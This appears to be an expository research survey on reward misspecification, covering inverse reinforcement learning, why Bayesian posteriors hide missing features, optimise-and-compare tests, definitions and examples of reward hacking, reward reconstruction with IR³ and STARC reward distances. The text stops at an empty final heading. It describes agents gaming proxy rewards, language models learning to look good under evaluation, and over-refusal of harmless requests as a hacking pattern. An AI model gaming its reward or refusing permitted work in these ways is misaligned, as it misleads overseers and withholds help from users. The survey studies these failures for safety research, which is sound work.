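# Measuring Objective Misspecification and Using the Measures in Inverse Reward Design and Learning from Fixed Demonstrations

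## Rewards, demonstrations and three ways an objective can be wrong

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with acting over many steps, an AI system's objective is usually a reward function, a rule that assigns higher numbers to better outcomes. The objective is misspecified when that function differs from what people want, or when no function the system can represent matches what they want. Research on the problem draws on robotics, statistics and AI safety. Much of it studies how to learn what people want from a reward function that a designer has written by hand or from a recorded set of demonstrations.

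It is hard to get an objective right, whether it is written as a reward or inferred from demonstrations. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) listed what a driver trades off (following distance, the kerb, pedestrians, speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane) and conceded that they could drive competently but could not state the weights with any confidence. They wrote that, in practice, engineers often tweak the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. Showing someone how to drive is easier than specifying the weights, but somebody then has to infer the weights from the behaviour, which requires assumptions that may be false.

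### The decision problem

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses a robot arm that moves cups from a shelf down to a kitchen table, with a laptop and a person nearby. This example is enough to introduce the formalism.

A state describes the scene at one moment, here the angles of the arm's joints and the position of the cup. An action is a command to the motors. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. Together with a reward function and a limit on the number of steps, these form a Markov decision process, the standard model of acting over time. It is called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state, possibly with some randomness,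 and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. A trajectory is the record of a single run, here one cup's path from shelf to table.

This formalism determines the best behaviour once a reward is given. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that the formalism does not specify where the reward comes from.

Most of the work on misspecification assumes a simple shape for the reward, a weighted sum of features:

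reward(ξ) = w · φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + …

Here ξ is a trajectory, φ(ξ) is a list of its measured properties, or features, and w is a list of weights. The kitchen robot has three features. One adds up the squared speed of the arm, and another adds up its distance from the table. The laptop feature is zero while the cup stays outside a sphere around the laptop and grows as the cup moves further inside. Negative weights on all three describe a person who wants the arm to move slowly, stay low and avoid the laptop. Roboticists often write a cost instead of a reward. The cost is the same sum with the sign reversed.

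Abbeel and Ng define a policy's feature expectations as the average total of each feature when the robot follows that policy, with later steps discounted so that they count for less. Because the reward is linear in the features, the policy's value is w multiplied by these averages. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore earn the same reward whatever the weights are. A robot that matches a demonstrator's feature expectations does as well as the demonstrator, even if it never recovers w, as long as the features include everything the demonstrator cares about.

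### From behaviour to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward from observed behaviour, and it has no unique answer. The abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* names the key difficulty as degeneracy, meaning that the observed policy is optimal under a large set of rewards. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, as Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) note in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

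People are also imperfect, so a learner needs a demonstrator model: an assumed rule that links a person's reward to the person's behaviour. The commonest one in this literature treats the person as Boltzmann-rational:

P(ξ | w, β) = exp(β w·φ(ξ)) / Z

Z is the sum of the same exponential over all possible trajectories, so that the probabilities add up to one. The inverse temperature β sets how closely the person follows the reward. At β = 0 every trajectory is equally likely, and as β goes to infinity the person always picks the best one. Ziebart and colleagues derived this form (with no separate β) by looking for the distribution over trajectories that matches the demonstrator's average features and otherwise favors no trajectory over another. Trajectories with equal reward are then equally likely, and those with higher reward are exponentially more likely. The formula is exact when each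 action has a certain outcome. Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation when outcomes are random.

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the exponential to single actions instead of whole paths, so an action becomes more likely the more reward the person can still collect after taking it. The two models can assign different probabilities to the same route. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes between two points, two of which share their first stretch. Under the path model, each route has probability one third. Under the action model, the separate route has probability one half and the other two have one quarter each, because the first junction offers two equally good actions.

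Because many rewards fit the same behaviour, Ramachandran and Amir keep a probability for each candidate reward instead of picking one. They update these probabilities with Bayes' rule, starting from a prior, which gives a probability to every list of weights before any demonstration. For each demonstration, they multiply the probability of each list by the probability that the demonstrator model gives to that demonstration under those weights, then rescale so that the total is one again. The result is the posterior, which serves as the prior for the next demonstration.

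As an example with made-up numbers, suppose the cup can take only three paths, β is 1, and the learner considers two hypotheses: the person cares only about the table (a weight of −1 on distance from it), or only about the laptop (a weight of −1 on closeness to it).

| Path | Distance from table | Closeness to laptop | Probability if only the table matters | Probability if only the laptop matters |
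|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, over the laptop | 1 | 2 | 67% | 9% |
| Around the laptop | 2 | 0 | 24% | 67% |
| High arc | 3 | 1 | 9% | 24% |

With even odds at the start, one demonstration of the low path raises the probability of the table hypothesis to 88%, and a second raises it to 98%. If the person does care about the table, the learner has quickly reached the right answer.

### Three faults in the same kitchen

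*A wrong proxy reward.* Suppose now that there are no demonstrations, and a designer writes the reward by hand. The designer puts −1 on distance from the table and tests the robot in a kitchen without a laptop, where every test goes well. In a kitchen with a laptop, the robot carries the coffee straight over the keyboard. If the true reward also puts −2 on closeness to the laptop, the low path scores −5, while the way round would have scored −2. The written reward was a proxy for the true one, and the two agreed only in the kitchen where the designer compared them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a similar example of a navigation robot whose designer had grass and dirt in mind and never thought of lava. Their remedy, inverse reward design, treats the written reward as evidence about the true one. In this kitchen, the designer could have chosen better weights, because the laptop feature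 already existed.

An objective can be wrong because it is *missing a feature*. If the person wants the cup kept away from her body, no weighting of speed, table and laptop expresses that wish. The true reward lies outside the hypothesis space, the set of rewards that the learner can represent. Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward is a weighted sum of the features plus a leftover term, their algorithm falls short of the demonstrator by at most an amount proportional to the largest value of that leftover. This guarantee is useful when the leftover is small, but when the missing feature is what the person cares about most, the leftover is most of the reward and the bound is weak. Richer models help, though Bobu and colleagues doubt that any of them will cover every motive a person might have, and they warn that a model which keeps growing to fit new data may overfit the latest observations.

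*A wrong demonstrator model.* This fault can occur even when the features are perfect. In the three-path example, suppose the person cares only about the table but cannot push the arm low enough for the low path. She takes the best path available to her, which goes around the laptop. A learner that assumes she could have taken any of the three paths raises its probability for the laptop hypothesis to 73%. A learner that accounted for her limitation would have stayed at even odds, because both hypotheses make her choice equally likely when only two paths are available. Steinhardt and Evans list errors like this one about what a person can do, as well as errors about what the person knows and about the person's long-term plans. For example, someone walks to a café without knowing it has closed, and the learner infers that they like walks.

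They also ran a small simulation of procrastination, in which a person has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last possible day. One learner modeled her as optimal apart from random noise. After she had put the work off for six days, it assigned a very high probability to the task being worth less to her than the effort. When she finished after all, this probability returned roughly to its starting value, because the model could explain her whole sequence of choices only as noise. A second learner also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a pattern in which people give the immediate present extra weight, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring about the task.

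Discounting is only one departure from the usual assumptions. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, observe that the standard models all treat the demonstrator as noisily optimal, and so will be wrong in most situations. They consider a model with no error at all unrealistic outside very narrow domains.

The last two faults are hard to tell apart because they can produce the same recording. If the person guides the arm in a high arc, she may be keeping hot coffee away from herself, or she may have a stiff shoulder.

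### Why the posterior does not expose a missing feature

Tracking uncertainty with Bayes' rule does not reveal when none of a learner's hypotheses fits, because the rule rescales their probabilities to add up to one however badly they all fit the data.

Suppose the person wants the cup kept away from her body and demonstrates the high arc five times. Each arc is about 2.7 times as likely under the laptop hypothesis as under the table hypothesis, so the posterior probability of the laptop hypothesis rises to over 99%. Yet that hypothesis fits the demonstrations poorly. Under it, she should have taken the path around the laptop two times in three, and the chance of five high arcs in a row is below one in a thousand. A demonstrator choosing paths at random would produce them more than four times as often. The posterior doesn't show this poor fit, and a robot acting on it will steer around the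 laptop, quite possibly carrying the cup past the person's elbow.

Statisticians have worked out the general case. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, give an approximation for the posterior after n observations:

posterior(θ) ≈ prior(θ) × exp(−n (d(θ) − d*))

θ stands for a hypothesis, d(θ) measures how far its predictions lie from the real source of the data (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, per observation), and d* is the smallest such distance that any available hypothesis achieves. Only the difference d(θ) − d* enters. In the kitchen, the table hypothesis is worse than the laptop hypothesis by exactly 1 per demonstration, and the posterior reflects that gap. The laptop hypothesis itself misses by about 1.4, and this number, the one that would betray the missing feature, cancels out.

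So more data of the same kind makes the learner more confident without making it right. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) states that, for a finite list of hypotheses and under standard conditions, the posterior settles on the one whose probabilities for the data are closest to the true ones, even if the truth is not on the list. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves a version for infinite-dimensional models. Gelman and Shalizi stress that the closest hypothesis may still have the wrong values for the quantities one cares about, which in IRL are the weights.

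They also think that adding a "none of the above" hypothesis would change the posterior substantially, even if someone could specify how probable it makes the data. They recommend a separate check, in which data simulated from the fitted model are compared with the real data. This would work immediately in the kitchen example, because the simulated person keeps going round the laptop and the real one never does. Bobu and colleagues make the same distinction for robots, between inferring which hypothesis is correct and considering whether any is. They build a score for the latter, called situational confidence, by inferring β along with the weights.

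### What fixed demonstrations rule out and what they allow

A set of demonstrations is fixed when the learner has only the recorded data to work with. Ziebart and colleagues, for example, had position data from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh over twelve weeks, covering about 13,000 trips before cleaning. A learner using these records cannot ask a driver which of two routes she prefers, or close a road to see what she does instead.

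Having only fixed demonstrations is a serious restriction when a feature is missing. In the kitchen, one could remove the laptop and ask for another demonstration. If the high arc persisted, the laptop could not be the reason for it. A recording in which the laptop never moves can't provide this evidence. Bobu and colleagues concede that a flexible hypothesis space can make the problem worse, because some hypothesis will explain each demonstration fairly well and the misfit will look like slight noise. Their solution is to collect much more human input, until no single hypothesis can explain all of it. With fixed data, this is possible only if the recording already contains the necessary variety.

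Fixed demonstrations give the learner more time to compute. Z, the sum in the Boltzmann formula, runs over every possible trajectory, and nobody can compute it exactly for a real arm. Bobu and colleagues replaced it with a sum over 1,500 sampled trajectories, each optimised for a random choice of weights, and evaluated the posterior on a grid. This was practical because the inference ran after the demonstrations were over. When a person pushes the arm in the middle of a task, the inference has to run in close to real time. Fixed data also allow a finer grid or a slower sampling method, and repeated analysis under different demonstrator models.

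Demonstrations also allow a test on withheld examples. Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to a fifth of the cleaned taxi trips and predicted the rest. On average, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the real one. This is good evidence that the model predicts routes, but weaker evidence that it captures what drivers value. Steinhardt and Evans illustrate the problem with a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that wrongly assumes she enjoys boring tasks still predicts her behaviour correctly 99% of the time.

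## Showing that a reward is misspecified

The kitchen designer found the fault in the proxy reward when the robot carried coffee over a keyboard. Researchers look for such faults deliberately by training a policy to maximize the proxy, then evaluating the policy with a reward they trust more.

### The optimise-and-compare test

The experiment has four steps.

1. Choose an environment, the proxy reward under suspicion, and a stand-in for the true reward.
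2. Train a policy on the proxy alone.
3. Score that policy with the stand-in.
4. Train another policy on the stand-in itself, with the same algorithm and the same amount of computing, and score it in the same way.

Without step 4, a low score in step 3 might only mean that the task is hard or the training weak. The difference between the two scores estimates the regret, the true reward lost by following one policy instead of the best one:

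regret = J(best policy) − J(policy trained on the proxy)

J stands for a policy's expected true reward. In the kitchen with the laptop, the low path has a true score of −5 and the way round has −2, so the regret is 3. No path scores below −5, so the proxy led to the worst available outcome. In the kitchen without a laptop, the regret is zero. Regret therefore depends on both the proxy and the environment, and low regret in one kitchen is only weak evidence of low regret in another.

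Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran a version of this test in four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty proxies. Four gave the right considerations the wrong weights, four captured a goal through the wrong quantities, and one measured traffic speed on only part of the road. They compared agents of different sizes, rather than comparing each agent with one trained on the true reward. Larger agents earned less true reward under five of the proxies: one with wrong weights, three with wrong quantities, and the one that covered only part of the road. The examples are few and hand-built, but they suggest that a badly chosen quantity is more dangerous than a badly chosen weight.

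In one of the traffic simulations, cars join a highway from a ramp. The true objective includes short commutes, and the proxy replaces commute time with average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car onto the highway, which slightly slowed the other cars. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp permanently. Most cars were already on the highway, so average speed rose, but the average commute became longer because the people on the ramp never arrived. The change was abrupt here and in three of the other harmful cases, so a trend fitted to the smaller agents would not have predicted it.

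A proxy can also pass the test and fail later, because a pass holds only for the amount of optimisation tried. When Pan and colleagues compared models of different sizes, they found no harm from a Riverraid proxy that put too little weight on smooth movement. When they varied the length of training instead, the true reward rose with the proxy for a while and then fell.

### What counts as reward hacking

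These agents' behavior is usually called reward hacking, where a policy scores well on the proxy reward but badly on the true reward. Defining it exactly is harder, because a score is only bad relative to some baseline.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some change of policy would raise one and lower the other. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable. If it rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because switching from cleaning the other two rooms to cleaning the attic alone raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies may randomise freely, every pair of rewards is hackable unless the two rank all policies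 identically or one of them is constant. Nearly every realistic proxy therefore fails this standard, even before training. They acknowledge that the definition is conservative, and it can't separate a dangerous proxy from a serviceable one.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. The proxy must correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy produces. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy earns. The correlation condition excludes proxies that nobody would have picked, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that this definition is less strict than that of Skalse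 and colleagues. A policy with high regret doesn't count as hacking if it still earns more true reward than the base policy.

All these definitions depend on the true reward, which is usually unavailable outside a simulator. Pan and colleagues could run their test because they wrote both rewards. With language models, researchers often treat one reward model (a network that scores responses) as the true reward and keep it out of training. The result is then relative to that model, and the model's errors carry over into it.

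Doing without any stand-in is difficult. Language models that hack their reward learn to look good under evaluation, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), and seldom fail at the whole task. Pan and colleagues replaced the trusted reward with a trusted policy, one that people had checked, and flagged agents whose actions differed too much from it. They reported results for three detectors on five tasks, scoring each by the probability that it ranks a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one. Random guessing would score 50%, and every detector scored below 60% on at least one task.

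### A small error that ruins the policy

Measuring the size of the proxy's error cannot always replace the training, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show with a three-state example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*.

An agent starts in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching an intermediate state, where the reward is −1. From there, one move takes it to a final state, where the reward is M, and it then returns to the common state. The agent can also stay in the common or intermediate state indefinitely. The intermediate state is an instrumental goal, worth reaching only because it leads to the final state, which is a terminal goal, worth reaching for itself.

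As an example with made-up numbers, let ε be 1/100 and M be 100. A full round takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best possible. The worst policy goes to the intermediate state and stays there, losing 1 at every step.

Suppose the designer wants to reward progress and writes a proxy that gives a reward of 5 at the intermediate state but is otherwise correct. A full round earns 105 under the proxy, or about 1.03 per step. Staying at the intermediate state earns 5 per step, so the proxy's best policy is to stay there, which is the worst policy for the designer.

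| Reward used for training | Intermediate state | Goal | What the best policy does | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1 | 100 | Keeps returning to the goal | 0.97 |
| Goal undervalued by half | −1 | 50 | Keeps returning to the goal | 0.97 |
| Slight pay for progress | 0.9 | 100 | Keeps returning to the goal | 0.97 |
| Slightly more pay for progress | 1 | 100 | Stays at the intermediate state | −1 |
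| Proxy in the text | 5 | 100 | Stays at the intermediate state | −1 |

The agent loses no true reward from an error of 50 at the goal, but it loses all of it from an error of 2 at the intermediate state. The threshold for the intermediate reward is εM/(1 + ε), which is 0.99 here. It depends on how rarely the agent can reach the goal, which is a property of the environment and can't be determined from the two reward functions alone.

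Averaging the error over the states that a policy visits doesn't solve the problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines reward hacking as a proxy far exceeding the true reward at some state and action, and measures a policy's misalignment by the average absolute gap between the two over its visits. The proxy that gives a reward of 5 is wrong by only 6, on a scale of about 100. Under the good policy, which rarely passes through the intermediate state, this harmful error averages 0.06, while the harmless error at the goal averages 0.49, about eight times as much. The harmful error averages 6 only under the policy that the proxy produces, and finding that policy requires optimising the proxy.

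Correlation is no more reliable. This proxy and the true reward have a correlation of 0.998 over the good policy's visits. Pan and colleagues saw something similar in their simulations, where hacking occurred despite strong positive correlations in most cases. The correlation was lower in trained agents than in agents near the start of training, but still high.

Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result. They define a state's value V as the reward to be expected from that state onwards under the best policy, relative to the long-run average. A proxy conflates reward and value to degree κ if, after shifting and rescaling, it equals

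(1 − κ) × true reward + κ × V

The proxy's best policy earns −1 per step if M is large enough and ε is small enough, however small κ is. For κ = 0.1, the proof covers every M above 900 with ε below 1/30.

This kind of error arises easily when a reward model learns from people's choices. Someone comparing two short clips of behaviour may well prefer the one that ends in a promising position, but the standard method assumes that she judges only the reward within the clips. Marklund and colleagues work out an extreme case with unlimited data, in which each comparison is between two single steps from the same state and the person takes full account of V. The learned reward is then V plus a constant. In the three-state example with ε = 1/100, this reward produces the worst policy when M exceeds about 1.01.

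Marklund and colleagues see the same pattern in an earlier Atari experiment on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder and stayed there instead of finishing the level. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder that keeps persuading patients to resist a compulsion for a minute but never cures them, since cured patients leave. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and they expect their exact definition of conflation to be too restrictive for real settings. But they offer two warning signs that apply more widely: a large reward that the agent cannot collect often, and a stepping stone towards it that the agent can revisit at will.

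### Errors that do little harm, and errors that help

Marklund and colleagues assume that the agent finds the best policy under the proxy reward. Language models usually learn by policy gradient, a family of methods that changes the policy in small steps and may stop long before it reaches the best one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts reward errors by how they affect the true reward during training.

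Their theory covers one prompt and a finite list of possible outputs. Each output y has a score, called a logit, and the policy chooses outputs with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of their logits. In the simplest version, no output shares features with another, and training changes the logits at this rate:

rate of change of y's logit = π(y) × (r(y) − V̄)

π(y) is the output's current probability, r(y) is its proxy reward, and V̄ is the policy's current average proxy reward. An output gains if it scores above the average, and it gains faster if it is already common. Proposition 1 in the paper adds terms for outputs that share features, so that a highly rewarded output can pull similar ones up with it.

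The formula shows why some errors in the proxy hardly matter. The average V̄ never falls during this kind of training, so an output whose reward starts below the average stays below it, and its own reward always pushes its probability down. If the output is poor, it makes little difference whether the proxy scores it far below the average or only slightly below. This reasoning fails when the output resembles highly rewarded ones, or when it is the best output and the proxy has wrongly scored it below the average.

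Errors on improbable outputs also have little effect, because π(y) multiplies the whole expression. Proposition 2 makes this precise. Suppose that the proxy and the true reward differ only on a set of outputs whose combined probability at the start is p. Training on either reward for a time T then gives policies that differ by at most δ in the probability of any event, provided that

p ≤ 2δ / (Δ × exp(10B²T))

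Δ is the largest error in the set and B is the length of the longest feature vector. The exponential makes the condition demanding. With B = 1, δ = 0.01 and Δ = 2 (the largest error possible on Shang and colleagues' scale from −1 to 1), p must be below about 5 in 10 million for T = 1 and below about 2 in 100 billion for T = 2. The proposition guarantees that an error on rare outputs is harmless for a given length of training, but the guarantee weakens quickly as training goes on. The proposition is compatible with Marklund and colleagues' theorem because the theorem concerns the best policy for the proxy, however long it takes to find.

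Some errors in a proxy reward can speed up learning. Suppose the best output has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and all the others have −1. If the mediocre output is much more common than the best one at the start, its logit grows faster, and the policy concentrates on it. Learning then almost stops, because the gradient nearly vanishes when one output has almost all the probability. A proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre output −1 prevents this. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start.

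An error of the same size can slow learning instead of speeding it up. If the proxy gives 0.8 to a common output whose true reward is −1, an error of 1.8, training can stall on that output. These effects on learning also complicate step 4 of the optimise-and-compare test. With a limited training budget, a policy trained on the true reward may do worse than one trained on a faulty proxy, so the measured difference can be negative even though regret cannot be.

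Shang and colleagues tested the idea by training Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to satisfy two constraints in each response. One scheme gave partial credit, with half the reward for each satisfied constraint. The other was all-or-nothing and rewarded only responses that satisfied both. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could get it to learn both. Both schemes tended to work when the constraints were about equally easy. But in some uneven cases partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so the model's starting probabilities of satisfying each constraint don't alone determine which scheme works.

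Their other experiment tested ranking accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model's quality. It is the share of comparisons in which the model scores the preferred response highest. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and measured the improvement with another reward model, ArmoRM, in place of the true reward. A modified accuracy, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the rejected responses all score below the language model's average, usually predicted the improvement better, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to improbable responses, as Proposition 2 might suggest, did not consistently help.

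### Reconstructing a reward from a model's outputs

All these tests require running the proxy, but a person outside the company that trained a language model may have only the model's outputs. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tries to recover the reward from those outputs and the outputs of the baseline, which is the same model before it was trained on that reward.

They consider reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons of responses and then train the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for moving away from the baseline. The ideal result of this training has a familiar form:

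π_trained(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(R(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response, R is the reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. This is the Boltzmann formula from inverse reinforcement learning, with a separate Z for each prompt, except that it weights responses by their probability under the baseline model instead of equally. The trained model takes the place of the demonstrator. If training tripled the probability of one response to a prompt and didn't change the probability of another, the first response's reward must be λ log 3 higher.

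Computing Z(x) would require summing over every possible response. Beigi and colleagues avoid this by training a network to pick out the trained model's response from a set of five. For each prompt, they collect one response from the trained model and four from the baseline, and the network scores all five. In the formula for the probability that a given response came from the trained model, Z(x) and the baseline's probabilities cancel, leaving only the exponentials of the scores. A network that does this task as well as possible has recovered R/λ, up to a constant for each prompt.

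The method was tested on five reward models whose scores could be computed. A version of Llama-2-7B was trained on each, the reward was reconstructed from that version's outputs, and the reconstruction was compared with the original.

| Known reward model | Rank correlation | Pairs ranked the same way | Win rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 48.5% |
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 49.2% |
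| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 47.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 48.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8% | 45.8% |

The correlation of 0.89 in the paper's abstract is the best of the five. The introduction's claim of at least 0.89 in every configuration does not match these results.

As the three-state example showed, a high correlation can hide a disastrous disagreement, so the last column is the more important one. It comes from an optimise-and-compare test in which Beigi and colleagues trained a new model on the reconstructed reward, and GPT-4 compared its responses with those of the original trained model. A win rate of 50% would mean that GPT-4 had no preference. In a separate comparison, the average score on the known reward was 2.15 for the baseline, 4.55 for the original trained model and 4.41 for the model trained on the reconstruction. A model that imitated the original's outputs scored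 3.78. This is fairly strong evidence that the reconstruction leads to much the same behaviour as the original reward, at least with the same training settings.

In the next stage, Beigi and colleagues look for hacking inside the reconstructed reward. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another network's internal activity as a small number of active features from a large dictionary. These features are patterns learned from text, unlike the kitchen robot's features, which were picked by hand. The score for a response is then the sum of the contributions of its active features. Using a set of responses already known to be hacked, they flag every feature that raises the reward on those responses by over two standard deviations more than it usually does. For a model that had learned to write long answers, they flagged 22 features, which fell into four groups: wordy elaboration,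 restatement, unnecessary caveats and padded lists.

The detection tests covered three kinds of hacking: over-optimisation of a synthetic reward, excessive length, and refusal of harmless requests. The flagged part of the reward ranked a hacked response above a normal one 86% to 91% of the time. The proxy reward did so 68% to 72% of the time, and simple rules such as measuring length did so 58% to 79% of the time. The abstract also gives a precision above 90%, but this figure is not in the paper's results tables.

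Retraining with a penalty on the flagged features cut the gap between proxy and true reward on the synthetic task from 1.86 to 0.41, while the best existing method tested left a gap of 1.08. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, and the model still refused about 91% of harmful requests.

### What a reconstructed reward can prove

Several rewards can fit the same outputs. For example, Beigi and colleagues note that adding to the reward any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the guessing game unchanged. We can therefore use the reconstructed reward to rank two responses to the same prompt, but not to tell whether the original reward scored one prompt's answers higher than another's. If λ is unknown, we also can't recover the reward's scale, since doubling both the reward and the penalty gives the same trained model.

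That result assumes that training reached its ideal end point and that outputs are unlimited. Actual training stops earlier, and Shang and colleagues' Proposition 2 then implies that two rewards differing only on outputs the baseline almost never produces will lead to nearly the same trained model. No method that relies on outputs alone can therefore tell them apart with a realistic number of samples. One of those rewards might contain a serious fault that longer training would bring out, so a clean reconstruction is poor evidence that the original reward was sound.

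Penalising a suspect feature and observing the effect gives better evidence of a fault than a correlation does. If a feature for unnecessary caveats adds to the reconstructed reward, and penalising that feature makes the model more useful, then something in training probably did favour caveats. This still doesn't establish that the original reward model computed anything like that feature.

The reconstruction alone also doesn't show which features are faults. The developers might have wanted a reward that favours caveats, for example. IR³ identifies faults using roughly 100 to 500 hacked examples, which somebody has to find and label beforehand. These examples serve as the method's trusted substitute for the true reward, and Beigi and colleagues concede that needing them limits the method's use against kinds of hacking that nobody has anticipated.

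## Measuring how far two reward functions differ

The optimise-and-compare test requires training a policy on every proxy, and its result reflects faults in the training as well as in the reward. Comparing the two reward functions directly would avoid both problems. The obvious measure is the L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of squared differences in reward over all transitions (a state, an action and the next state). It can overstate or understate how far the two functions differ.

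Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that the L2 distance between two reward functions can be arbitrarily large when they order policies identically and arbitrarily small when they order policies oppositely. Suppose a system chooses once among three actions whose true rewards are 10, 9 and 0. The proxy (100, 90, 0) leads to the same choices as the true rewards but lies at an L2 distance of about 121 from them. The proxy (9, 10, 0) ranks the second-best action first, yet its distance is only 1.4. Even rewards with opposite preferences can be close if they are very small. For example, (0.010, 0.009, 0) and its negative are less than 0.03 apart.

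### Changes that leave the ordering of policies alone

Positive scaling multiplies a reward function by a positive constant. This multiplies every policy's expected total reward by the same constant, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Potential shaping pays the agent for entering some states and charges it for leaving them. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward to

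R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Suppose γ is 0.9 and one state has a potential of 100 while all others have 0. Shaping adds 90 to the reward when the agent enters that state and subtracts 100 when it leaves. If the agent leaves one step later, the loss of 100 is worth 90 at the moment of entry, so the two cancel. If it stays forever, it loses 10 per step, and those losses, discounted to the moment of entry, also total 90. Over an endless run, all the shaping terms cancel except the potential of the starting state, which no policy can affect.

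Designers use shaping to guide learning without changing the goal. The harmful proxy in the three-state example also rewarded progress, but it gave the reward at every step spent in the intermediate state and never subtracted it afterward.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls two rewards equivalent if scaling and shaping turn one into the other. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies under any transition function, as long as the states, actions and discount factor don't change.

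When the transition function is fixed, S′-redistribution also leaves the ordering of policies unchanged. It moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. For example, if an action leads to two states with equal probability, rewards of 0 and 10 for the two outcomes can be replaced by 5 and 5. The reward for an impossible transition can take any value. Two reward functions order all policies identically exactly when some combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution turns one into the other.

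### Three steps to a distance

STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that remove all these harmless differences before measuring.

1. Canonicalise: replace each reward with a standard representative of all the rewards that shaping and redistribution can produce from it.
2. Normalise: divide the result by its size, so that scaling no longer matters. A result of zero everywhere stays as it is.
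3. Measure the distance between the two results.

Each step leaves some choice. The representative in step 1 can be the one with the smallest L2 size. Another option, which is easier to estimate in large environments, starts from any fixed policy π, such as choosing actions at random:

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s)

V(s) is the expected total reward from state s under π, and E averages over the possible next states S′. The formula gives the expected gain from taking action a once and then following π, instead of following π from the start. Skalse and colleagues call this Value-Adjusted Levelling.

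In the three-action example, if π chooses uniformly, both versions of step 1 subtract the average reward. The true reward (10, 9, 0) becomes about (3.67, 2.67, −6.33). Dividing this by its length, 7.79, gives (0.47, 0.34, −0.81). The same steps normalize the proxies, and the L2 distance between the results can range from 0 to 2.

| Proxy | After centring and scaling | Distance from true reward | True reward lost at the proxy's optimum | Largest loss over all pairs of policies |
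|---|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 90, 0) | (0.47, 0.34, −0.81) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (9, 10, 0) | (0.34, 0.47, −0.81) | 0.18 | 1 | 1.9 |
| (10, 0, 9) | (0.47, −0.81, 0.34) | 1.63 | 0 | 9.9 |

The proxy (10, 0, 9) is much further from the true reward than (9, 10, 0), although only the first leads to the best action. This is because the distance depends on all pairs of policies, not only the optimal one. The first proxy ranks the worthless third action just behind the best one and the second action, worth 9, last. If the first action becomes unavailable, a system trained on this proxy earns 0 instead of 9. Gleave and colleagues use the same pattern to show why a proxy that passes the optimise-and-compare test can still be dangerous in a slightly different environment.

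The last column also covers policies that randomise. Under (10, 0, 9), a policy that takes the first action 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time scores 9, the same as always taking the third action. Switching from the randomised policy to the third action lowers the true reward by 9.9. Under (9, 10, 0), the worst switch is from always taking the first action to taking the second 90% of the time and the third 10% of the time, which lowers the true reward by 1.9.

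### What the distance guarantees

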